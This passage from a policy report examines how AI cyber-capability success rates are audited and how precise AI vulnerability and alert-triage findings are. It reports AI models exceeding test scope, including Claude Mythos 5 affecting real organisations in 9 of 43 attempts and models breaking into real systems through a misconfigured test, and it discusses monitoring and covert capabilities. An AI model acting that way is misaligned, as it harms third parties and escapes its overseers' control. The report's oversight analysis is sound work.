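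The International Network's guidance of July 2026 builds on that draft. Under it, evaluators should record the model version, the provider, the exact version of the test code, the prompts and whether safeguards were on, and they should report the uncertainty. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* similarly lists the system tested, its tools and scaffold, the elicitation methods, the resources available and the checks on the results. An auditor would also need the number of attempts and the denominator to calculate a confidence interval.

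The International Network's guidance does not cover agent tests, although it says that many of the practices apply to them. Capture-the-flag tasks and cyber ranges therefore need additional rules, for example on scaffolds, internet access and what counts as cheating. The guidance also does not specify what an evaluator with little money should do first. For a success rate, the best first step is probably to report the number of attempts, the outcome of each and the full configuration. Testers already have this information, and an auditor needs it to begin.

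## Government and industry arrangements for auditing

Most outside tests of commercial language models depend on the developer's agreement. The public bodies that run these tests mainly measure success rates themselves and rarely check the rates that companies publish.

### AISI and CAISI

AISI is a research body, not a regulator, so it tests unreleased models by agreement with their developers. Such agreements can give it access that the public doesn't have. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI tested Claude Mythos 5 with its cyber safeguards disabled and with internet access, which AISI normally allowed at the time. In 9 of 43 attempts at a capture-the-flag task, the model went beyond the scope of the test and affected real people and organisations.

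AISI published an incident report on 4 August 2026. On 23 October, AISI and Anthropic each published an analysis of the incident, so readers could compare two accounts of the same events, which they can't do for most of AISI's success rates. AISI no longer allows internet access by default, so its later rates may be hard to compare with its earlier ones.

Auditors can test a model with public weights without the developer's help. In July 2026, AISI published results for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, which it chose as candidates for the most capable open models in security.

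CAISI also relies on agreements. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes earlier agreements that gave NIST, CAISI's parent agency, access to major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after release. Those agreements left out the other leading developers and did not provide for public reporting of the tests. CAISI does publish evaluations of open Chinese models. In November 2025, it tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking and found it the most capable Chinese model at the time but still behind the leading American ones.

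### The joint assessment of Kimi K3

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI published their joint assessment on 23 July, so readers had a first estimate of the model's abilities before anyone could download it. Because of how Moonshot hosted the model, the two organisations could run only some of their security tests.

Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. It did not take full control of the target in any of the 41 tasks, while the most capable models did so in an average of 20. It finished The Last Ones in one of ten attempts. The best American models had finished it in six and seven of ten attempts.

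The two bodies disclosed the number of attempts on the range, the limit of 100 million tokens, the state of the safeguards and the main differences from a real network, such as the lack of active defenders. A reader can use these details to calculate a Wilson interval of 2% to 40% for Kimi K3's success rate on the range. The assessment does not describe the prompts or the scaffold, or include transcripts, so outsiders can't re-score the attempts or repeat the test exactly.

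It also places models on a common scale, where 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of solving a task. A model that solves 10% of a set of tasks would solve about 53% of them if it moved up 400 points. Kimi K3's position on this scale comes from ExploitBench alone, so it has a wider margin of error than the other models' positions.

### The international network

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science began as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. According to NIST, the American commerce secretary announced its launch during the AI Seoul Summit in 2024. The network met in Seoul again in July 2026, the same month it published its guidance on automated evaluations.

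The network develops shared methods but doesn't certify companies' results, and its guidance isn't binding on its members or the companies they test. It did not name the two models in its joint testing exercise, so readers can't use the published success rates to check any developer's figures. The network's main contribution to auditing is a common list of what to record, which would make it easier for one country's institute to check another's work.

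### Executive Order 14409

*Executive Order 14409* (2026), signed by President Trump on 2 June and published in the Federal Register, gave several American government agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for benchmarking the cyber capabilities of AI models, and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency that also protects government systems, decides which models qualify after consulting other officials.

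The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for developers. A developer can ask whether a model still in development meets the threshold. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Public release may come later still. The order states that this section does not authorise any mandatory licence or approval for new models.

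Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that an earlier draft had asked for a longer window of 90 days. Craig McDonogh, a consultant cited by PPC Land, says that Trump delayed signing the draft after objections from industry figures, including David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser on AI.

The US administration finished designing its tests of AI models' hacking abilities by early August, days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' systems. Rozen (2026), in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, reports that a White House official gave no immediate details of the metrics or of how the government would report results. Companies can decline to take part (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*).

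The public therefore knows who runs the process, how long access lasts and that the process assesses hacking ability. It doesn't know the tasks, threshold, number of attempts, token budget or grading rules, or even whether the result is a success rate. The order allows agencies to share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate" but does not require them to publish anything.

The Congressional Research Service warns that the voluntary scheme could leave gaps if major developers decline to join, if the definition of a covered model is too narrow or if the review is too short to find the risks. It also mentions that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. Companies may therefore worry about what the government could do if they refuse to join.

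### The White House accord

In September 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord with the White House that contained four commitments but no dates. A government task force on AI adopted its charter the following month, as Gold (2026) reports in *White House's AI task force gets to work*. The task force told AI companies to report incidents, according to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

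*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates set for AI companies after a meeting on 3 December. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also "aim" to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

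These commitments are still voluntary and set no deadline for the auditor's findings. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the controls should ensure that models don't access digital or technical systems "in unexpected ways". This goal concerns how models behave, so a company could meet every deadline without anyone checking a success rate. The auditors' contracts will determine whether they also examine capability tests and whether the public sees their findings.

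### Binding rules in the United States and Europe

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties apply to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and, when they release a new frontier model, summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. The law defines catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Success rates on security tasks are therefore relevant under SB 53 only as evidence about the risk of an incident of that size.

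New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers above the same revenue threshold to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026) from the news site The Paypers. The fine for a first violation can reach $1 million.

Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, goes further on outside review by requiring annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) as the first state law to require such audits.

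The EU's AI Act requires companies to evaluate general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, and companies can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice. Those that sign the code's safety chapter agree to test for risks including large-scale cyberattacks, use independent external evaluators, and report to the European Commission's AI Office. They can skip external evaluation if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they can't find a qualified evaluator. Their reports should include random samples of inputs and outputs from the evaluations. The AI Office could use these to spot badly worded prompts or grading mistakes, but a small sample would not be enough to recalculate a success rate.

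None of these four sets of rules requires developers to report per-task success rates. A developer can comply by describing its tests and conclusions in more general terms. An auditor in Illinois might still examine the rates if a company's safety framework depends on them.

Federal law could change this before the first Illinois audit. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), a discussion draft in the House of Representatives, opens with frontier AI governance. According to the Congressional Research Service, it would set out frameworks for transparency, assessment and security testing. Anthropic also drafted a bill, which leaked. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, doubts that Anthropic's bill would be better than no bill, because it would override so much state law.

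### Developers' reports and contracted evaluators

Companies publish much more about their models than the law requires. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), for example, presents the company's case on misalignment (the risk that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend) in eight numbered claims. The first is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, though the company acknowledges in the limitations section that these might be stronger than it believes. If they were, low success rates in its tests would be less reassuring.

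Developers also contract outside evaluators such as Irregular, which add expertise and a second set of tasks. However, Brundage and colleagues observe that this work usually takes place under individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of the results.

### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's reviews of Anthropic show how much the terms of access matter. The reviews cover Anthropic's arguments about risk rather than success rates on security tasks, but an auditor of success rates would face the same problems with access.

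*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published on 20 October, is METR's first review of the August report. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions during Anthropic's review.

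Jurkovic and colleagues agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic harm was probably low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on the company's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

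Anthropic had by then agreed to give METR wider access. 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, reports that from mid-October, six METR staff could use Anthropic's internal tools and systems almost as freely as the company's own risk team. They also received company computers and a workspace, and Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis.

The results of this deeper access appeared on 5 November in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR's earlier *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, on the report from February 2026, found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its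 conclusion.

Deeper access also brought more redaction. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential details that might speed up its competitors' work. METR could still publish its main conclusions on risk and say whether its findings depended significantly on redacted information. Readers therefore got a better-informed assessment than in the October review, but had to take more of it on trust.

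Anthropic also found a gap in its own checks while preparing for outside scrutiny. Its paper *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company had searched about 141,000 transcripts of security tests and found three cases in which a model had broken into real systems. In August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, staff found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity.

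All four cases happened in tests built by the same evaluation partner. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error in the partner's tests connected them to the open internet. An audit of a success rate should therefore also check the evaluator's set-up, even when the evaluator is an outside company.

### Graded assurance levels

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit can support. The last column of the table gives their estimate of when each level would become feasible.

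| Level | Duration | Typical access | Typical checks | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model, with safety filters on or off, and some internal documents | The auditor's own tests | Already |
| 2: moderate | At least several months | Some internal workings, samples of training and test logs, and staff interviews | Repeating a sample of the company's tests | Early to mid-2026 |
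| 3: high | Several years | Full access to all models and relevant decisions | Continuous monitoring, reviews of major decisions | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4: very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, unannounced inspections | Active search for deception by several teams | Possibly late 2027 |

The dates for the top two levels assume large investments soon after the proposal. The proposal recommends level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

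Level 2 is the lowest level at which the auditor would repeat the company's own tests and so directly verify a published success rate. The auditor would also develop a statistical signature of the model to check that the tested version matches the one customers use. The 30-day access period under Executive Order 14409 is long enough for level 1 but too short for level 2. The 90 days in the earlier draft would have come closer to what level 2 requires.

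An audit of a single success rate doesn't need everything in level 2, such as staff interviews or training data. The full level matters more for an audit of whether the company as a whole is managing its risks.

Some of the authors work for organisations that carry out such assessments or plan to, including AVERI, METR and Apollo Research. They would benefit from more demand for audits. Under the proposal, however, other bodies would accredit auditors and check their work, which would limit the auditors' freedom.

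### The case for voluntary and classified tests

Security agencies have information about real attacks that they can't share with a private auditor. A classified benchmark can use that information, and developers can't train a model on its tasks because they have never seen them. A secret threshold also makes it harder for a company to tune a model to score just below it. Companies may reveal more to a government under a promise of confidentiality, such as the one in the order, than to an auditor who publishes its findings.

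The administration also wants to avoid slowing down American companies. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents the order as a way to both advance innovation and protect critical infrastructure. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the order, according to Newsday.

Outsiders can't check a classified benchmark for faulty tasks and grading errors, as they have done with public benchmarks. Its designers may be more careful, but there is no reason to think they never make such errors. A faulty task could keep a dangerous model's score below the threshold or put a harmless model's score above it.

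### The case for independent audits

An independent audit would let someone without a stake in the result look for these mistakes. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as third-party assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and staff who do classified work, so they could keep the tasks secret.

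The federation's proposal would leave the scheme voluntary and the final decision with the agencies. The argument for mandatory audits is that a company can refuse a voluntary one when it expects a bad result. The published audits would then come disproportionately from companies with good results, much as reporting only the best of five runs overstates a model's success rate. A legal duty would also prevent competitors from avoiding a cost that careful companies bear.

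The main risk is that audits become a formality. Few people have the skills to do them well, so if a law required hundreds of checks, many could be done by auditors who only confirm that the right documents exist. Brundage and colleagues also worry about such "checkbox" audits. They would encourage audits through government purchasing rules and clearer insurance cover, and they want a government-backed non-profit that can withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

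### The case for self-assessment with disclosure

A developer has every version of its model, knows how to get the best performance from it and can test it months before release. It also has more records than an outsider could easily handle. Anthropic, for example, searched 481 million transcripts. If the company publishes its reasoning in detail, any expert can look for flaws in it, whereas an audit relies on the few people given access.

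However, the same company decides what to disclose. Readers of Anthropic's public risk report could not see the examples that lowered METR's opinion of the company's monitoring. Anthropic found its fourth security incident only because it was preparing records for someone else. Self-assessment seems to work better when an outsider may ask to see the evidence.

### The main disagreements

The American government designed its voluntary tests in two months, while Illinois will not require an audit until about 18 months after it passed its law. New models arrive several times a year, which is too often to review a whole company each time, so it would make sense to do a small re-run of the tests for each major model and a full review less often.

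Running the attempts to measure a single success rate costs little compared with staff, legal agreements and secure facilities. The Federation of American Scientists accepts that an extra assessor would add time and expense, but considers this manageable because the research centres already have the contracts and equipment. A small developer would find a fixed annual cost harder to bear than Google would, which is one argument for rules that apply only to developers above a revenue threshold.

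**Liability.** A company that breaks the White House accord faces no fixed penalty. SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but protects reasonable statements made in good faith. The law gives companies a reason to check their figures, but it may also encourage vague claims that nobody can disprove. Auditors could be sued for approving a figure that turns out to be wrong. Brundage and colleagues propose legal protection only for auditors who follow good practice.

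**Independence.** Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time, whereas a bank can't dismiss its supervisor. He also argues that METR has too few staff and quotes its admission that some of them have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. The rules for financial auditors would probably exclude some of those people. METR's published criticism suggests that it is willing to disagree with Anthropic, but doesn't answer the objection that its access depends on Anthropic's consent. Government-funded research centres would be independent of the developers, but not of the government.

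Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, and 27 other organisations asked the president to publish the voluntary framework in a letter dated 9 September 2026 (ARI, 2026). The signatories ranged from the Center for American Progress on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right. They accepted that some parts might have to stay confidential but wanted the standards, requirements, structure and operational details made public. They also warned that sharing the framework only with the largest companies would disadvantage smaller and open-source developers.

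There is a strong case for keeping the tasks secret and a reasonable one for keeping the exact threshold secret. The case is much weaker for the number of tasks and attempts, the token budget, the state of the safeguards and the margin of error, because publishing these would not help an attacker or let a developer train for the test. UK AISI and CAISI published several of these details for Kimi K3 within a week of its release. The agencies behind the classified benchmark could do the same for American models without revealing any tasks.

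## How likely a model's finding is to be real

A security team can't tell from a model's success rate, even an audited rate of 95%, how many of the model's reports about the team's software will be true. Tests on known vulnerabilities, such as CyberGym, mostly use code that contains a flaw, so they measure how often the model succeeds when there is something to find, but not how often it would report a flaw in sound code. A program that flagged every piece of code it read would never miss a vulnerability, but its reports wouldn't help the team distinguish flawed code from sound code.

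### Precision, recall and base rates

Recall is the share of the real problems present that a model reports. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless items that it flags, and the base rate is the share of all items that contain a real problem. Together they determine precision, the share of the model's reports that are real:

precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

Here *r* is the recall, *f* the false-alarm rate and *b* the base rate.

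Suppose 20 of 1,000 pieces of code are vulnerable. A model with a recall of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5% flags 16 of them and 49 of the other 980. Of the 65 flagged pieces, 16 are vulnerable, a precision of about 25%. If 200 of the pieces were vulnerable, the same model would flag 160 of them and 40 of the other 800, and its precision would be 80%.

| Vulnerable pieces | Recall | False-alarm rate | Real reports | False reports | Precision | Weeks to review, at 20 reports a week |
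|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80% | 5% | 16 | 49 | 25% | 3.3 |
| 200 | 80% | 5% | 160 | 40 | 80% | 10 |
| 20 | 100% | 5% | 20 | 49 | 29% | 3.5 |
| 20 | 80% | 1% | 16 | 10 | 62% | 1.3 |

When 20 pieces are vulnerable, a team that can review 20 reports a week would need more than three weeks to review the 65 reports, and would find about five real vulnerabilities a week. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 1% would let the team find the same 16 vulnerabilities in just over a week. Perfect recall would add the other four but barely change the precision.

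Precision also falls as code improves. If the team fixes the 16 vulnerabilities, only four remain for the next scan to find. At the same rates, the model would make about three correct reports and 50 false ones, a precision of 6%. A tool that did well on neglected code may therefore do badly on well-maintained code.

Test sets with equal numbers of real and harmless items hide this effect. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) tested models on 100 security alerts, half of them real. Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught all 50 real alerts and wrongly flagged 4 of the harmless ones, for a precision of 93%. If only one alert in 100 were real, at the same rates it would correctly flag 10 of every 1,000 alerts and wrongly flag 79, for a precision of 11%. GPT-5 raised no false alarms, but 50 harmless alerts are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of 7%. At that rate, its precision would be about 12% if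 one alert in 100 were real.

### Measured precision in vulnerability reports

*How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* (Heelan, 2025) describes running OpenAI's o3 model 100 times on the same 3,300 lines of Linux kernel code, which contained a vulnerability that Heelan had already found by hand. The model found it in 8 runs, reported no bug in 66 and produced 28 false reports. (These add up to 102, so either some runs produced two reports or one of the counts is slightly off.) About 22% of its reports were therefore correct, even though Heelan had told it to report nothing rather than a false bug. With 12,000 lines of code, o3 found the known bug only once in 100 runs, but another of its reports described a real vulnerability that Heelan hadn't known about. He estimated one useful report for every 50 or so useless ones.

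Semgrep, a company that sells code-scanning tools, ran a broader test a few months later, reported in *Finding vulnerabilities in modern web apps using Claude Code and OpenAI Codex* (2025). The two coding agents searched 11 open-source web applications for six types of vulnerability, and Semgrep's staff checked all 445 findings by hand. They confirmed that 46 of Claude Code's 330 findings were real (14%), as were 21 of Codex's 115 (18%). Semgrep calls these percentages true positive rates, a term that usually means recall, but they measure precision.

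Precision varied widely by type of flaw and by application. Claude Code's precision was 22% for flaws that let one user open another's records, and 5% for SQL injection, in which a user's input alters a database query. For the first type, all 10 of its findings in one application were real, but none of its 7 findings in another were. Semgrep told the agents in its prompt that someone had already reported several vulnerabilities of the type they were looking for, which may have encouraged them to report something even when the code was sound.

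Newer models are much more precise. In Semgrep's *3.5x more true positives* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 reached a precision of 71% and GPT-5.5 reached 69% with a carefully tuned prompt. Their recall was only 13% and 9%, mainly because they never examined most of the relevant code. Semgrep's own product, which lists the places to examine and passes them to Opus 4.8 one at a time, had similar precision (69%) and a recall of 44%. Semgrep has a commercial interest in that comparison. The 2025 and 2026 tests used different code and prompts, so better models may not account for all the improvement in precision.

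Other published figures are higher still. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), which reviews how well AI systems find, confirm and fix vulnerabilities, includes two. In mid-2025, companies that received reports from XBOW's agent judged 72% of 886 to be genuine, and by May 2026, reviewers had confirmed 90.6% of 1,752 findings by Mythos Preview. Lbath and colleagues were looking for the best demonstrated performance, so a typical team should expect less. Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026), in *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, found that in October, 94.5% of the reports from an open model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, were true on one production codebase. They let each model review its findings and discard doubtful ones before they counted the rest.

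Mozilla's experience also suggests that filtering matters. Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month in Firefox during 2025 and 423 in April 2026. In remarks quoted by the blogger Simon Willison, it attributes the increase to both more capable models and better ways of separating real findings from noise.

Results for specialised detection tools are less encouraging. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026) sampled 6,442 reports on real projects and found many false ones from both language-model tools and traditional scanners. The study used Codex to judge the reports, so Codex's mistakes affect the results.

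### What counts as real

Precision also depends on who decides that a finding is real and what they require. In November 2026, a free scanning service from Anthropic sent 45 reported vulnerabilities to the maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool. Stenberg (2026) writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the maintainers confirmed five as vulnerabilities and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs, and one was so wrong that its suggested patch would have created the vulnerability it described. Precision was 11% for vulnerabilities and 91% for vulnerabilities and ordinary bugs combined. The maintainers had recently become stricter about what they accept as a low-severity vulnerability, so more of the 45 reports might have counted as vulnerabilities a year earlier.

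People's reports to curl were often wrong too. According to *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026), about 15% of submissions were valid over the long term. The share fell to 5% in 2025, when people sent in large numbers of reports that a model had made up. The project stopped paying for reports in early 2026. Stenberg (2026), in *ignore the slop*, writes that made-up reports have practically disappeared since the spring. The models' remaining weakness is telling a vulnerability from an ordinary bug and judging how serious it is.

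Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives results for 1,752 findings that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical in severity. Outside security firms checked most of them. They judged 90.6% to be real, but only 62.4% to be both real and of high or critical severity.

*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compares severity ratings in Anthropic's public ledger of findings. Among findings with ratings from both Claude and the software's maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. If nearly every report is rated high, a team with time to review only 20 can't use the ratings to choose which ones.

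Garrity also doubts the precision of about 91%, because the ledger listed 247 findings as withdrawn or duplicates and only 202 as fixed. Those counts are a reason for caution but don't refute the figure, because the ledger covered about a tenth of all the findings, and more than 2,000 of those listed were still waiting for a fix or a verdict.

### Filtering alerts

In alert triage, filtering out false alarms can also remove real attacks, and a closed alert may never get a second look. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) tested this in a simulated company network. A language model removed about 90% of the false alarms it saw, but it also closed 31% to 44% of the attacks. If 10 of 1,000 alerts were real, those rates would leave about 99 false alarms and about six or seven attacks. Precision would rise from 1% to about 6%, but the model would miss about three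 or four attacks.

*SIR-Bench* (2026) estimates that experienced analysts detect 85% to 90% of attacks and correctly reject 70% to 80% of false alarms. On the same 1,000 alerts, they would keep about nine attacks and 200 to 300 false alarms. Their precision would be lower than the model's, but they would miss only one or two attacks. *SIR-Bench* weights recall nine times as heavily as precision when scoring systems, because a false alarm wastes time but does no direct harm.

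Canale got better results by restricting which alerts the model could close. A fixed policy sent the highest-risk alerts to analysts and let the model decide only the rest. In the first three simulations, the model closed none of the 25 attacks left to it, and the whole system detected 61% of all attacks with 5.8 false alarms a day. On three new simulated networks, the model closed four attacks. The system detected only 17% of attacks of the types that Canale had held back from tuning.

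A model with high precision can also miss many attacks. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4.1 on 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from an attack. The model could search the surrounding logs before deciding whether to close or escalate an alert. With the best of five standard methods, it escalated 134 attack alerts and, by calculation, only about one harmless alert. Its precision was therefore about 99%, but it missed 40% of the attack alerts. With all five methods, the model was much more likely to close an attack alert when its searches returned nothing, although an empty result may only mean that the model searched in the wrong place.

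Tsegai and colleagues then designed a system that requires stronger evidence before it closes an alert. It missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts. They developed the design after studying failures on the same alerts, so these figures may overstate its performance. The attack alerts were also easy to separate from the harmless ones, because two detection rules produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. A simple filter on those rules would have missed only 2.2% of the attack alerts. The test therefore doesn't show how well the new system would do when attacks and ordinary activity trigger the same rules.

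### The cost of sorting reports

Reviewers' time usually costs more than running the model. Stenberg (2026) estimates in *High volume AI vulnerability reports* that curl's maintainers take hours to days to assess an issue, and says that better reports take longer. If a review takes four hours, reviewers spend 16 hours per real finding at 25% precision and just under six hours at 71%. In Semgrep's 2026 test, Opus 4.8's tokens cost $0.77 per real finding.

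The supporting material in a bug report also needs checking. According to *Copilot or Culprit?* (2026), bug reports written with AI tend to be more complete but aren't necessarily more valid. Many include a reproducer, a test meant to demonstrate the bug. Maintainers rejected 23.5% of the AI-generated reproducers, compared with 5.1% of those not generated by AI.

The British government met the same problem in the pilot that DSIT and NCSC described in June 2026. Over a month, teams from nine government organisations used frontier models to scan public government code, each with its own method. One team built a chain of six AI agents in which each agent challenged the previous one's conclusions, and a person then checked every line. Another ran traditional scanners first, then had models use the results as leads, look for ways separate weaknesses could combine, and drop findings that didn't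 hold up. A third turned the lessons of an audit covering hundreds of services into reusable instructions, so that each scan followed the same procedure.

The teams made 407 findings and spent £13,000 on tokens, or about £32 per finding. The case study doesn't state how many reports the reviewers rejected, so these figures don't show what share of the findings were real. If the 407 had already passed review, nearly all may be real. If they were unfiltered and the models were only as precise as Claude Code in Semgrep's 2025 test, about 57 are real, at £228 in tokens each. Some were certainly real, because the organisations fixed every critical weakness. The case study concludes that triage is essential because agents produce findings far faster than people can check them.

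AISI's engineers reached a similar conclusion when they spent two weeks testing a copy of the institute's cloud research platform. *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* compares three methods. In the first, a coding agent read the source code and reported problems. In the second, an autonomous agent started with an ordinary researcher's access and tried to reach data it shouldn't see. In the third, a security researcher directed the model and approved each action.

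Having the model read the source code took the least effort to start and produced the most reports rated high or critical, but it also produced the most noise. Many of the reported problems were less serious than the model claimed or impossible to exploit. Some were deliberate design choices, and others had a safeguard elsewhere in the code that the model had overlooked. Only the most experienced engineers could sort these reports, so this method ended up taking the most staff time. The other two methods each found a serious flaw that routine review would probably have missed. The exercise cost less than £1,000 in tokens, but AISI doesn't give the number of reports or staff hours, so readers can't calculate the precision or full cost of any method.

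A correct report can also go unfixed. Lbath and colleagues found that maintainers had fixed 25% of the reports that Anthropic sent them after review by a security firm, and 5% of those it sent directly. The two groups differ in age and severity, so review may not explain the whole gap. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) argues that open-source projects should count accepted fixes per hour of maintainers' time instead of candidate findings per dollar. This measure would include the time maintainers spend on false reports, which a count of findings leaves out.

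### Repeated runs and second opinions

Running a model again usually turns up more vulnerabilities. On one of Semgrep's applications, three identical runs of an agent produced 3, 6 and 11 findings that only partly overlapped. Galea Curmi and Wilde ran 24 configurations twice each on one codebase. Depending on the configuration, between 35% and 83% of the two runs' combined findings appeared in both. But more runs also produce more false reports. At the rates Heelan measured, 28 runs of o3 would have a 90% chance of finding the known bug at least once and would produce about eight false reports.

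A team could instead keep only the findings that appear in both of two runs. Agreement is good evidence only if the runs would not make the same mistakes. In the example with 20 vulnerable pieces among 1,000, suppose chance alone decides which pieces the model flags in each run. About 13 real findings and two or three false ones would appear twice, raising precision from 25% to 84%. But if the false alarms come from a fixed misunderstanding, such as not knowing that another part of the program checks the input, all 49 would appear in both runs. With the same 13 or so real findings, precision would fall from 25% to 21%.

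Requiring agreement also discards real findings. Galea Curmi and Wilde confirmed 265 separate security flaws, and only one model found 14% of them.

A second review by a model can help, depending on how it is set up. Tsegai and colleagues tested two methods that made the model reconsider its decision within the same conversation. One corrected 16 wrong decisions but changed 79 right ones to wrong, and the other corrected 25 but changed 132 right ones to wrong. In the system they designed, a separate judge weighed the proposed decision against the evidence and a challenge from another agent, which had not seen the reasoning behind the proposal. The judge corrected 31 wrong decisions and changed no right ones to wrong. Galea Curmi and Wilde had each model review its findings in a new session, but they treat this review as a filter and not as independent proof, because a model can also reject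 a real finding.

Reviewers that use the same model often make the same errors. All five standard methods in the alert test used GPT-4.1, and 26 of the 225 attack alerts got past all five. If the methods' misses had been independent, the expected number would have been about nine. A majority vote among three investigations missed 54% of the attack alerts, while a single short investigation missed 40%.

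Using models from different companies reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because they may have learned from similar data or examined the same parts of the code. Agreement means more when the second check uses different evidence, for example by running a test case instead of rereading the code. In August 2026, Stenberg announced that neither Anthropic's Mythos nor OpenAI's Codex Security could find anything more in curl. *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026) reports that Fort's company's system then produced 29 reports, and that its work led to the discovery of six new vulnerabilities. Fort was promoting his own product, but the six vulnerabilities show that the two models' failure to find anything was weak evidence that curl had no vulnerabilities left.

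## When a defender can rely on a model's output

Suppose a security team wants to rely on a model because it has a published success rate of 95%. The rate justifies reliance only if four premises are true:

1. The testers measured the rate correctly.
2. The test tasks resemble the team's own.
3. The team uses the configuration that the testers tested.
4. The team can catch the remaining errors or bear their cost.

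If each of the four premises had a 90% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all four were true would be about 66%. The published success rate matters less if the team can easily and reliably check every output, because wrong outputs then waste the team's time but do little other harm.

### How each premise can fail

In the August 2025 final of the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the American military research agency DARPA, systems built by seven teams searched real open-source software for vulnerabilities that the organisers had planted, and tried to fix them. The systems worked for about 143 hours without human help. A team scored points for a proof of vulnerability, an input that makes the program fail, and more points for a patch. The organisers tested each patch against the proofs from all the teams.

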